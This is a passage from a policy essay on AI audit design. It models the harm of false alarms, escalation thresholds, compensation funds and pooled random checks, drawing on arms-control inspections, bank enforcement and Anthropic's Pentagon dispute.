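| Possible reduction in total revenue in 2026 | Multiple billions of dollars |
| Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
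| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| Expected revenue lost when one partner switched to a rival model | More than $100 million |
| Contract that a financial technology company cut in half | From $10 million to $5 million |

The designation directly caused Anthropic to lose the Pentagon's own contracts and the contractors who obeyed Hegseth's announcement. The halved contract looks more like a stigma cost, since the customer cited the "situation" with the Pentagon as its reason for not committing to more. More than 100 business customers also told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

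These figures are claims that Anthropic made to win a lawsuit, and several of them were forecasts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company kept growing after the designation, but its revenue might have been higher without it. In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic still warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). Companies list many risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't establish that the losses occurred.

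The courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and her order is permanent (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

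The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that restrictions built into Claude could stop it from doing what the military needed, and that this was a security risk the law covers. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

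The judges also considered whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing. The law normally requires the government to notify a supplier and consider its response before acting. In an urgent case, it may do both afterwards, as soon as practicable. The majority was satisfied because the Pentagon had given its reasons promptly and then let Anthropic contest them. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

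On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open that month, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Anthropic therefore has one ruling that the government treated it unlawfully and another that upholds a closely related designation, so a nervous customer can find support for either view.

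Anthropic openly admits that it restricts what Claude will do, and this dispute is about whether those restrictions are a security risk, which an inspection could not have settled. In an AI audit, by contrast, the authority can often test its suspicion and clear the developer if the suspicion is wrong. Formal clearance therefore suits an audit better, but a court may still have to intervene if the parties disagree about what the rule means.

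### Who should pay for an honest mistake

If an authority has to compensate every party it wrongly suspects, it may become too timid. In the base example, about 73% of escalations are false alarms. If each false alarm cost the authority €13 million, an escalation would cost it about €9.5 million on average. Officials would have good reason to ignore weak triggers, including some that would have led them to violators. They might also keep hopeless cases open, because closing them would mean paying.

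A separate fund avoids much of this problem. Suppose the twelve developers pay into a fund that compensates any of them after a false alarm. At the base example's rates, the regulator would raise an average of about 0.6 false alarms per round of audits. If compensation is €13 million per false alarm, the fund would need about €7.6 million per round, or €637,000 from each developer. It would also need a reserve, since two false alarms in the same round would cost €26 million.

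The fund should cover only part of the loss, because a developer that expects full compensation has less reason to keep the clear records that would let it explain an odd test result quickly. The fund could pay 70% of a measured loss, and nothing to a developer that withheld evidence. Some of the money would go to violators the authority failed to catch. If the deep check catches 80% of violators, about 7% of the closed cases involve a violator. The fund should therefore be able to reclaim its money when the authority reopens a case and proves a violation.

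Even with a fund, officials may worry about headlines that count each payment as a mistake. But an authority that never pays anything may become careless. The fund could reasonably pay when the authority made an honest mistake, and the authority could pay when it leaked, exaggerated or denied the developer a hearing. Officials can avoid these payments for misconduct and still act on every trigger.

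OLAF's record gives this approach a little support. White expected the Franchet and Byk ruling to change OLAF's procedures, but the ruling did not stop the office from publicizing its cases. Twelve years later, OLAF issued the press release about the Greek researcher. The risk of paying €56,000 was apparently too small to make it overcautious, or even careful enough. Much larger awards could have a different effect. In the cucumber case, the EU's aid worked somewhat like a separate fund, because it did not come out of Hamburg's budget.

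### Penalties for accusers who act in bad faith

Sometimes the accuser should pay instead. Two arms control treaties provide for this.

Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the organization's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. To stop it, three-quarters of all Council members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, it examines whether the accuser should bear any of the costs.

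The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, puts the burden on the accuser instead. An inspection requires the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. If the Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

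| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does not vote | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Possible penalty for abuse | Some or all of the inspection's cost | Cost of preparations, or suspension of rights |

The cost of an inspection would hardly deter a powerful state that wants to embarrass a rival or look inside its data centers. Losing the right to request inspections could be a stronger deterrent, but it could also prevent a state from raising a genuine concern later. An AI treaty could let a suspended state pass its evidence to the inspectorate, which would decide for itself whether to act.

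These clauses punish abuse rather than error. They probably would not have helped China get redress for the Yinhe search, because American officials seem to have believed their intelligence. A state that made an honest mistake could still agree to pay the direct costs of a search that finds nothing, such as those of a ship's delay, without admitting bad faith.

Companies can make false accusations too. In the EU, a business that builds on an AI model must give reasons and describe the relevant facts when it complains about the model's provider. But the fines in Article 101 apply only to providers of general-purpose models, so most companies that complain in bad faith would not face them.

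The less often the authority can prove bad faith, the larger the penalty must be to deter false complaints. Suppose a rival would earn €5 million from customers who leave a suspected developer, and a false complaint has a 20% chance of causing an escalation. The complaint is then worth €1 million to the rival on average. If the authority can prove bad faith in only one false complaint in ten, the penalty has to exceed €10 million to make lying unprofitable.

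A penalty for accusations that prove false would frighten an employee who has seen something worrying but isn't sure what it means. EU whistleblower law therefore protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if they were mistaken, and requires penalties only for those who knowingly reported false information. An AI authority should apply the same test to companies that complain, and should have to prove that a company knew its accusation was false before penalizing it.

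## Keeping the authority willing to escalate

An authority that worries about lost customers, broken treaties and claims for damages may leave an alarm alone, and sometimes it will be right to. Let *p* be the authority's own estimate of the chance that a party has broken a rule, *B* the benefit of catching a violation, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *C* the cost of the deep check. If the check always finds a violation where there is one, the authority should escalate when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and the cost:

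p × B > (1 − p) × F + C

Moving every term with *p* to the left gives the lowest probability at which escalating is worthwhile:

p > (F + C) ÷ (B + F)

The table sets B at 100 and C at 1, in any unit, and compares this threshold with the 26.9% chance of a violation after an alarm in the base example.

| Harm of a false alarm (F) | Bar for escalating | Does a 26.9% alarm pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Yes |
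| 10 | 10.0% | Yes |
| 35 | 26.7% | Barely |
| 40 | 29.3% | No |
| 100 | 50.5% | No |

When each false alarm does 40 units of harm, the authority ignores all 67 alarms, although 18 of them point to real violators. By its own figures, this is the right decision. Following up every alarm would bring 1,800 units of benefit, but the 49 false alarms would do 1,960 units of harm and the checks would subtract another 67. Urging the authority to follow up the alarms anyway would make matters worse unless the harm of each false alarm first fell to about 35 units.

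Officials may also hold back when escalating would be worthwhile for society. Suppose a false alarm does only 10 units of harm, but officials take all the blame for it. They get credit for only a quarter of the benefit of catching a violation, because a prevented disaster makes no news. For them B is 25, so their bar is 31.4%, and they ignore an alarm that society would want them to pursue.

### How caution can feed on itself

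An authority that finds its alarms too weak can switch to a stricter trigger. Suppose the new trigger catches 60% of violators and raises a false alarm against 0.5% of innocent parties. Among 1,000 audited parties, the authority now escalates against 12 violators and about five innocent parties. The change spares 44 innocent parties, but the audit misses eight of the 20 violators instead of two. An observer who learns of an escalation should now put the chance of a violation at 71%, so the five wrongly suspected parties look much guiltier than they would have before.

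This can raise the bar again, because the harm of a false alarm depends on what observers believe. If the harm is 40 when an escalation raises observers' estimate from 2% to 26.9%, and harm grows in proportion to that rise, then it reaches 111 when the estimate goes to 71%. The bar then moves from 29.3% to 53.1%, so the authority drops alarms of 35% or 50% that it would have pursued before. Once observers notice that only very strong evidence leads to an escalation, the next innocent party suffers more from a false alarm.

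The spiral has a limit because observers cannot be more than 100% sure. The harm in this example therefore cannot exceed 158, and the bar stops rising at 61.6%. The authority would still act on an alarm stronger than that, but shallow checks may never produce one, in which case it would never use its power to look deeper. The spiral also depends on observers who respond to each change in probability, as investors do, rather than to a single threshold, as the bank does.

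Pooling reverses the process. If the authority also runs random deep checks on 20% of the parties without an alarm, observers put the chance of a violation at only 7.3% after any deep check. The harm of a false alarm and the bar fall by the same proportion, to 8.5 and to 8.7% respectively. The authority knows which checks followed an alarm, so after an alarm it still puts the chance of a violation at 26.9% and has good reason to act.

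### Chemical inspectors whom nobody has called

The spiral is a theory, and the obvious place to look for it is among powers that authorities have but do not use, such as the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). No member demanded one in the 28 years after the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any member request an "investigation of alleged use", the convention's procedure for suspected attacks.

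Two cases in 2026 gave members a reason to start. In February, five European countries accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with the poison epibatidine. Germany (2026) told the Executive Council in March that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons program. Yet the five countries used only the convention's clarification procedure. They sent their request on 5 March and Russia replied on 13 March, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May.

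The other case is Sudan, whose army allegedly dropped chlorine in 2024 during the civil war. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on every member to support an investigation that included a challenge inspection. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reported that, eleven months later, several countries had formally asked for clarification. On 30 November 2026, allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) still described calls for clarification and investigation, and mentioned no challenge inspection.

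Fear of stigmatizing an innocent state is a poor explanation for these two cases. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the United States declared in April 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons, and imposed further sanctions in July 2026. A government that has already publicly declared a state guilty and sanctioned it is not holding back an inspection to protect that state's reputation.

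An authority that declines to escalate may be protecting its own reputation. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser even if the accused is guilty and has hidden the evidence. Marc-Michael Blum, an expert quoted in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, thought an inspection in Russia would probably achieve little, because whoever made the poison had probably used an ordinary laboratory and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. In Sudan, inspectors would be looking for signs of a common industrial chemical about two years after the alleged attacks. Sudan's own committee has already reported finding no evidence, and its report would become much more convincing if an international team also found none.

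The formula can include this fear. If the deep check catches only half of violators, and the accuser loses F whenever it finds nothing, the bar doubles. It rises from 10% to 20% when F is 10, and from 29.3% to 58.6% when F is 40. An AI authority that cannot be sure of finding a hidden copy of a model would face the same problem. Improving the deep check would therefore make the authority more willing to escalate and its closing letters more convincing.

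Protecting intelligence is another plausible motive, because a request for a challenge inspection must include information that supports the concern. Human Rights Watch had to ask the United States to publish the evidence behind its sanctions on Sudan's army chief, which suggests that Washington was reluctant to reveal it. But the five European countries had already named the poison in their allegation, so secrecy is a weaker explanation in the Russian case, unless they were hiding how they knew which site to inspect.

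*Politics* matters because the inspectors cannot start an inspection by themselves. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that the organization's mandate "can only come from the member states". A state that demands an inspection of Russia must expect Russia to demand one in return. The Council's voting rule prevents a minority from blocking an inspection, but it does not make a reluctant state more willing to request one.

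States also have milder tools. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. In a technical assistance visit, for example, a government invites the inspectors to its own territory to take samples and identify a poison. This can confirm an attack without entering the suspected attacker's laboratories. The US think tank FDD (2026) urged the five European countries to request such a visit over Navalny. It also complained that OPCW members had only issued diplomatic statements, excluded Russia from a leadership role and asked for clarification.

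The explanation that best fits the record is that governments had milder tools available and also feared finding nothing. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because governments rarely publish their reasons for not acting.

### What milder tools missed in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal. The OPCW's staff doubted for years that the declaration was complete, and tried to resolve the gaps through special missions and talks. After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, the new government let them investigate further. The OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations might have been part of the chemical weapons program. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025 and collected about 6,000 documents.

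In June 2026, Syria added facilities, munitions and storage sites to its declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Inspectors verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. The milder tools had shown that something was missing but were too weak to find it.

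It is unclear whether a challenge inspection would have done better. The state that requests one has to name a site, and Assad's government could have moved the bombs or refused to cooperate. The United States, Britain and France had identified particular sites by April 2018, when they fired missiles at them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) relays the question of why the United States did not request an inspection first, if its intelligence was that specific. One possible answer is that the strike was meant to punish an attack, and an inspection could not have done that.

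The IAEA can request a special inspection on its own initiative, yet it has attempted one only twice, in Romania and North Korea in the early 1990s. It had grounds for a third attempt in Syria. After Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused follow-up visits. Olli Heinonen, who had run the agency's inspections, publicly argued for a special inspection, but the agency never requested one.

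By then Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, so there was little left to find. North Korea had answered the agency's last formal request by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency also had another route, which its Board used in June 2011 to find Syria in non-compliance on the evidence already available. These explanations are at least as strong as any concern for Syria's reputation. The agency took a similarly gradual approach after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In early 2026 it was still waiting for a special report from Iran on three bombed sites it had been unable to inspect, according to The Times of Israel's *Standoff with Iran over nuclear inspections cannot last forever, says IAEA chief*.

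The records of the CWC and the IAEA suggest that legal design alone will not keep a power in use. An inspection under the CWC is hard to block, and the IAEA's inspectorate can act on its own initiative, yet both powers have gone unused for years.

An inspection power also becomes harder to use the longer it goes unused. The OPCW trains its inspectors for challenge inspections and says they are ready, but many member states have not made their own preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated an airport or other point where inspectors could enter, and 107 had not supplied a record of which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. An AI authority that never asks for a model's weights will likewise have no secure room to examine them in when it needs one. This lack of preparation raises C in the formula. A long period without inspections probably also raises F, since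 the first challenge inspection in three decades would be world news whatever the inspectors found.

### Bank regulators acted more when the public could watch

In 1989, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, a new law required US bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders against banks, which they had generally kept secret. If publicity made authorities timid, the regulators should have become more timid after the law passed. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compared their behavior before and after the change.

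Orders from the secret period were hard to find, so Kleymenova and Tomy developed a new sampling technique in a 2019 version of the study. They found that once regulators had to publish their orders, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more standard wording. Regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that they cared how their actions looked.

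A crisis was under way, so regulators would have had more to do anyway. *Observing Enforcement* examines the crisis and competition between banks as alternative explanations. The change was bigger where newspapers were popular, which the crisis alone would not obviously explain, although those counties may have differed in other ways. If the sampling missed some secret orders, the study would also overstate how much enforcement grew.

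A small change to the formula can explain why publicity had the opposite effect from the one the spiral predicts. The public may blame a regulator for a violation it missed as well as for a false alarm. If missing a violation costs the regulator *M*, the bar becomes:

p > (F + C) ÷ (B + F + M)

With F at 40 and M at 60, the bar for escalating falls from 29.3% to 20.5%, so the 26.9% alarm clears it again. Publicity makes an authority less willing to escalate if it mainly increases the harm from false alarms, and more willing if it mainly increases the harm from missed violations. After hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed, Americans were probably more worried about missed violations. An AI authority might feel the same pressure after a serious accident, and the opposite pressure when people are worried about losing a technological race.

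These bank orders also came later in the process than an escalation does. Supervisors had usually examined the bank and found a problem, so a false alarm was less likely than after one odd test result. The study therefore supports publishing an AI authority's decisions on proven violations more than publishing its suspicions. The greater reliance on public signals also suggests a risk that an AI regulator that follows the news may investigate a recent scandal and neglect a gap in a test that only it has seen.

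### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can hesitate to escalate even when few people would see them do it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after its assets had tripled in two years. A review published the next month by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not made it fix the problems they found quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had begun drafting a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement to correct problems, in 2022 and still had not finished it when the bank failed.

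Fear of stigma is a poor explanation, because the law kept the findings and the planned agreement secret. The review pointed to other causes. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of this size. The bank had grown so fast that it moved to a different supervisory team. Staff also told reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion and show that they had followed due process.

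In effect, their superiors had raised the threshold without stating a number. An AI authority's threshold could rise the same way if every layer of management asked for one more test before signing a request for the weights. Each request for a test might be reasonable, but together the tests could take longer than the model stays in use.

An outsider would have trouble noticing if an authority became less willing to escalate. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) reports that the number of Federal Reserve enforcement actions fell sharply in 2020 and stayed low under presidents of both parties. The drop could mean that banks became safer or that supervisors became slower to act, and the count alone can't distinguish the two. An AI authority should therefore publish both how many alarms it received and how many it pursued, in totals large enough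 to protect the parties.

### Smaller steps, with a deadline on each

A regulator can escalate more easily if it takes a small step first. The invented regulator could privately ask all 67 parties with an alarm for their change records before asking any of them for weights. Suppose this clears 80% of the innocent parties and, by mistake, 5% of the violators. About 17 violators and ten innocent parties remain, so each has a 63.6% chance of being a violator. Even if observers later learn how selective the regulator has been and this raises the harm of a false alarm from 40 to 99, the bar for asking for weights is only 50.3%. The regulator can therefore pursue the 27 strongest cases, whereas without the records it would have ignored all 67.

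The ten innocent parties that remain are worse off, because everyone who hears that their weights were requested will think they are probably guilty. The step also misses about one violator that a full check would have caught.

The larger danger is that the authority stops there. The clarification requests over Sudan and the unfinished memorandum at Silicon Valley Bank were small steps that put off a bigger one. Russia answered its European accusers in eight days, but a quick reply settles nothing if nobody has to decide what happens next. Each step therefore needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline passes. For example, if the developer has not explained the gap within ten working days, the regulator would have to request the weights unless a named official decides otherwise.

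An AI treaty could use the same default. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a suspected state five days to explain itself, after which the state that raised the concern may ask for an inspection. If the treaty's inspectorate had to make that request whenever the explanation failed, no single government would have to act as the accuser. The Council could still refuse the request, so its consensus rule would also need to change.

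### Triggers that bind the authority

A binding trigger means officials no longer decide whether to escalate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI incidents that might need an international response. In that paper, escalation means bringing in other countries to deal with an incident, not opening up one developer's systems on suspicion. Both decisions need a threshold, and both fail if it is too high.

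Their framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The assessor first checks whether AI caused the incident and whether the rules cover it. Three kinds of incident then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has lost control of its system. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The later criteria cover the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and near misses.

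Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to a milder "alert" and three to nothing. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database holding 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was low, but the near miss was worth telling others about.

They also found that some thresholds in existing laws will miss serious cases. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thief does next, so the condition for reporting may be met without the developer knowing. Other thresholds are too vague to test. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must judge whether harm to a person's health is "serious" without any agreed scale.

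By contrast, the EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms use thresholds that a firm can check, such as an outage that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients. The invented regulator could adopt a similar rule that requires it to ask a developer for an explanation whenever a model's refusal rates in two matched tests differ by more than ten percentage points. The twelfth developer's gap of 27 points would meet that threshold. Such a rule also protects officials, because they can truthfully say that it required them to ask.

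Two of the three discarded cases show the limits of a fixed sequence of criteria. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but the case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An inquiry might be needed to find that out. In the other case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not warn the authorities before that person attacked a school. The framework excluded this case because AI did not cause the attack, even though it involved an alleged failure to escalate.

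Ten cases are also too few to show how often the framework would raise a false alarm, and Gomez and colleagues set out to find missed incidents. The false alarm rate matters because a binding trigger can do more harm than good. In the base example, forcing the authority to pursue every 26.9% alarm yields a net benefit of 1,243 per 1,000 audits if a false alarm does 10 units of harm, and a net loss of 227 if it does 40. A legislator should bind the authority only when the trigger is strong enough to produce a net benefit, or after pooling and confidentiality have reduced the harm from false alarms enough to do so.

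A developer may also learn to stay just under a published threshold. The authority can make this harder by combining weak signals, much as Gomez and colleagues group incidents with the same root cause. Suppose a signal is five times as common among violators as among innocent parties. One such signal raises the chance of a violation from 2% to 9.3%, below even the 10% bar. Two independent ones raise it to 33.8%, above the 29.3% bar. The signals must be independent, so two odd results from the same faulty test count as only one.

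Some problems have no single event to set off a trigger. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that reacts to any such case would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal rise in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. But nobody has agreed on how to count these cases or what rate is normal, and the developers hold most of the data. Until that changes, developers will in practice set their own baselines.

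### Making inaction visible

Ignoring an alarm usually leaves no trace, while escalating it creates a file, a complaint and perhaps a headline. An authority can correct this imbalance by requiring written reasons for every decision not to escalate. The note should give the estimated chance of a violation, the threshold for escalating and the evidence that would change the decision. An official who has to record a 26.9% chance against a 29.3% threshold may notice that a slightly better test would settle the case.

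Written reasons can become boilerplate, as they did in the bank orders. They can also make officials so afraid of a bad record that they escalate everything. Requiring the same short note when the authority does escalate would put equal pressure on both choices.

Someone then has to read the notes. The Silicon Valley Bank review was useful but came after the failure, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered. An independent reviewer could instead pick ignored alarms at random and order the deep check. In the base example, if the authority had ignored all 67 alarms, a sample of ten would include at least one violator about 97% of the time. The reviewer would then learn that alarms of this kind deserve attention before any led to an accident. Outsiders who heard about one of these checks could not tell whether new suspicion or random selection had prompted it, so the review would also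 add a little pooling.

Under a treaty, a reviewer could not simply order an inspection of a state that nobody wanted to accuse. It could still examine old requests for clarification and tell all members which ones never received a satisfactory answer.

### Protection for honest mistakes

Officials should not risk their savings or careers because a reasonable escalation turned out to be a false alarm. A law can protect them from personal claims if they followed the procedure and recorded their reasons at the time. This protection should not cover leaks or statements that presume guilt. A separate fund can compensate a wrongly suspected developer who cannot claim against the official.

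This remedy addresses only one source of hesitation. The supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank seem to have worried less about lawsuits than about whether their superiors would find the evidence sufficient. A government that hesitates to demand an inspection of Russia fears retaliation and embarrassment, and no statute can protect it from those. Aviation offers a broader model, which Gomez and colleagues cite for near misses. International aviation rules require investigations meant to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. An AI authority could investigate its own false alarms and missed violations in the same way, as long as the minister or council above it does not use the findings to punish whoever made the decision.

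The EU's AI Office has had its inspection powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to call its caution a habit. The office could record from the start how strong each alarm was and what it decided to do in response. In a few years, that record would show whether the office had begun to require stronger alarms before escalating, and whether it did so because false alarms had done real harm or because officials had grown used to waiting.

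## Comparing three audit designs on the same numbers

A designer can compare publicity, secrecy and pooling by running the same 1,000 invented audits through each. With the base example's rates, 67 audits raise an alarm, 18 against violators and 49 against innocent parties. The comparison needs four more assumptions:

- An innocent party loses 40 units if observers learn of its deep check and their updated belief exceeds 20%.
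- It loses 2 units if they learn of the check but their belief stays below 20%.
- Every deep check costs 1 unit.
- If the authority keeps a deep check secret, the news still leaks 30% of the time.

If 40 units stand for the €13 million false alarm estimated earlier, one unit is worth €325,000. The totals include only harm to innocent parties and the cost of checks.

Under *Design A*, the authority announces every escalation. Under *Design B*, it keeps them secret. Under *Design C*, it keeps them secret and also gives a deep check to a random 20% of the 933 parties without an alarm. Observers know which design is in use, but a leak does not reveal why the authority chose a party.

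| Per 1,000 audits | A: announced | B: secret | C: secret, with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep checks | 67 | 67 | 254 |
| Innocent parties checked | 49 | 49 | 235 |
| Innocent parties exposed | 49 | 15 | 71 |
| Updated belief about an exposed party | 26.9% | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| Harm to innocent parties | 1,960 | 588 | 141 |
| Cost of checks | 67 | 67 | 254 |
| **Total if the authority follows up every alarm** | **2,027** | **655** | **395** |
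| Bar for acting on an alarm | 29.3% | 11.6% | 1.6% |
| Violators missed | 20 | 2 | 1.6 |

Design C exposes nearly five times as many innocent parties as Design B, but each loses 2 units instead of 40. This lowers their total loss by 447 units, while the extra checks cost 187 units.

The bars for escalating come from the authority's rule, with the benefit of catching a violation set at 100. The expected harm of a false alarm is 40 units under A, 12 under B (30% of 40) and 0.6 under C. Under A, as in the earlier example, the authority ignores the 26.9% alarm, and all 20 violators escape. This avoids the 2,027 units of harm and cost, so A looks perfect if only wrongly accused developers are counted.

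The random checks in Design C do not meet the authority's rule either. A party without an alarm has only a 0.2% chance of being a violator, well below the 1.6% threshold. Officials who decided case by case would never order such a check, so the audit rules have to require a lottery.

### Changes that reverse the ranking

Design C's lead depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption, with the authority again following up every alarm.

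| Change | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,027 | 655 | 395 | C |
| Leaks also reveal why the authority chose a party | 2,027 | 655 | 954 | B |
| 10% of secret checks leak | 2,027 | 263 | 301 | B |
| 44% of secret checks leak | 2,027 | 929 | 461 | C |
| A deep check costs 3 units | 2,161 | 789 | 902 | B |
| The larger loss starts at a belief of 5% | 2,027 | 655 | 3,076 | B |
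| The larger loss starts at a belief of 30% | 165 | 96 | 395 | B |
| The base rate is 1% | 158 | 88 | 389 | B |
| The base rate is 10% | 1,935 | 675 | 2,900 | B |

If leaks reveal the reason for a check, the random checks no longer hide who was suspected. The 49 wrongly suspected parties suffer 588 units of expected harm, as under Design B, and the authority still pays for 254 checks. Innocent parties picked at random suffer another 112 units, but even without that harm Design C would cost more than B. Design C stays ahead only if fewer than about 47% of leaks include the reason.

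That condition may be hard to meet. When news of the EU's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came out, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeated Euronews' account of both the requests and the hacking incidents behind them. A random check on another developer that month would have done little to make the two companies look less suspect.

Design B does better in both base-rate rows, but for opposite reasons. At 1%, an alarm raises observers' belief only to 15.4%, so pooling has no large loss to prevent. At 10%, belief after a deep check is 29.9% even with the lottery, and the random checks expose many more innocent parties to the full loss. The same thing happens at the original base rate if observers don't know about the lottery or don't believe in it, and treat every deep check as a sign of suspicion. Design C would then cost 3,076 units, so the authority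 has to publish the lottery's rules and let someone independent confirm that it follows them.

Shrinking the lottery to random checks on 5% of the parties without an alarm would lower C's total to 171 units. C would then beat B as long as at least about 3% of secret checks leak. But observers' belief would be 15.9%, much closer to the 20% threshold at which customers leave. A designer who is unsure of that threshold could accept the higher total of a 20% lottery in case customers leave at a lower belief.

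Whether the lottery is worth having depends on the leak rate. With 20% random checks, B leads to smaller losses than C if fewer than about 12.5% of secret checks leak. If more than about 88% leak, B's bar rises above 26.9% and the authority doesn't act, just as it doesn't under A.

The SEC's record falls between those limits, with 19% of investigations public within ten trading days and 44% by the time they closed. These figures count disclosure by any source, including the company itself, so they don't measure leaks alone. Blackburne and colleagues also cite a median of 64.5 days from opening to disclosure among fraud investigations that companies disclosed. If an AI check ended within two months, news of it would have less time to leak. But journalists watch a dozen leading AI developers more closely than they watch thousands of listed companies.

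The authority's inaction under Design A is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the base rate were 2.25% instead of 2%, or catching a violation were worth 113 units instead of 100, the same alarm would be just enough to justify acting. Nobody could measure an AI authority's inputs that precisely, so two reasonable officials could disagree about whether to act.

### What the comparison leaves out

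Design B has a lower total than A in every row because the totals leave out any benefit of publicity. We can use them to see how much harm secrecy avoids, but not whether publicity would have done more good.

The comparison leaves out deterrence because it assumes the same base rate of violations under every design. If developers noticed that the authority under A never followed up an alarm, more of them might break the rules. A modest rise in violations would make an alarm strong enough evidence for the authority to act on. Secrecy under B and C need not weaken deterrence much if the authority can usually prove its case.

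*The public's interest in a warning* can change the ranking. Suppose customers avoid a violator only when they think the chance of a violation exceeds 20%. Under C, no customers are warned off before the authority proves its case. Under B, leaks accidentally warn the customers of about five violators. If each early warning is worth more than about 48 units, B overtakes C, and above about 109 units A overtakes both. A warning worth that much would also give the authority enough reason to act under A. But a designer who values warnings this highly should first consider a notice about the specific danger, which does not require accusing anyone.

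*Retaliation between states* could make random checks harmful. Suppose the audited parties are states, and each innocent state whose deep check leaks does another 40 units of damage by retaliating, whatever the reason for the check. Total losses would be 1,243 units under Design B and 3,217 under C, because the lottery gives more states an occasion to retaliate. States might object less to random inspections they had accepted in advance. But these totals could also be too low, because one state's withdrawal could end inspections at every site in that country.

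The comparison also leaves out what investors lose when insiders sell to them during a secret inquiry, and it assumes that a deep check always finds a violation.

### A checklist for judging a real scheme

A change in any of the numbers below can affect which design is cheapest or whether the authority acts. Each limit assumes that everything else stays as in the original comparison.

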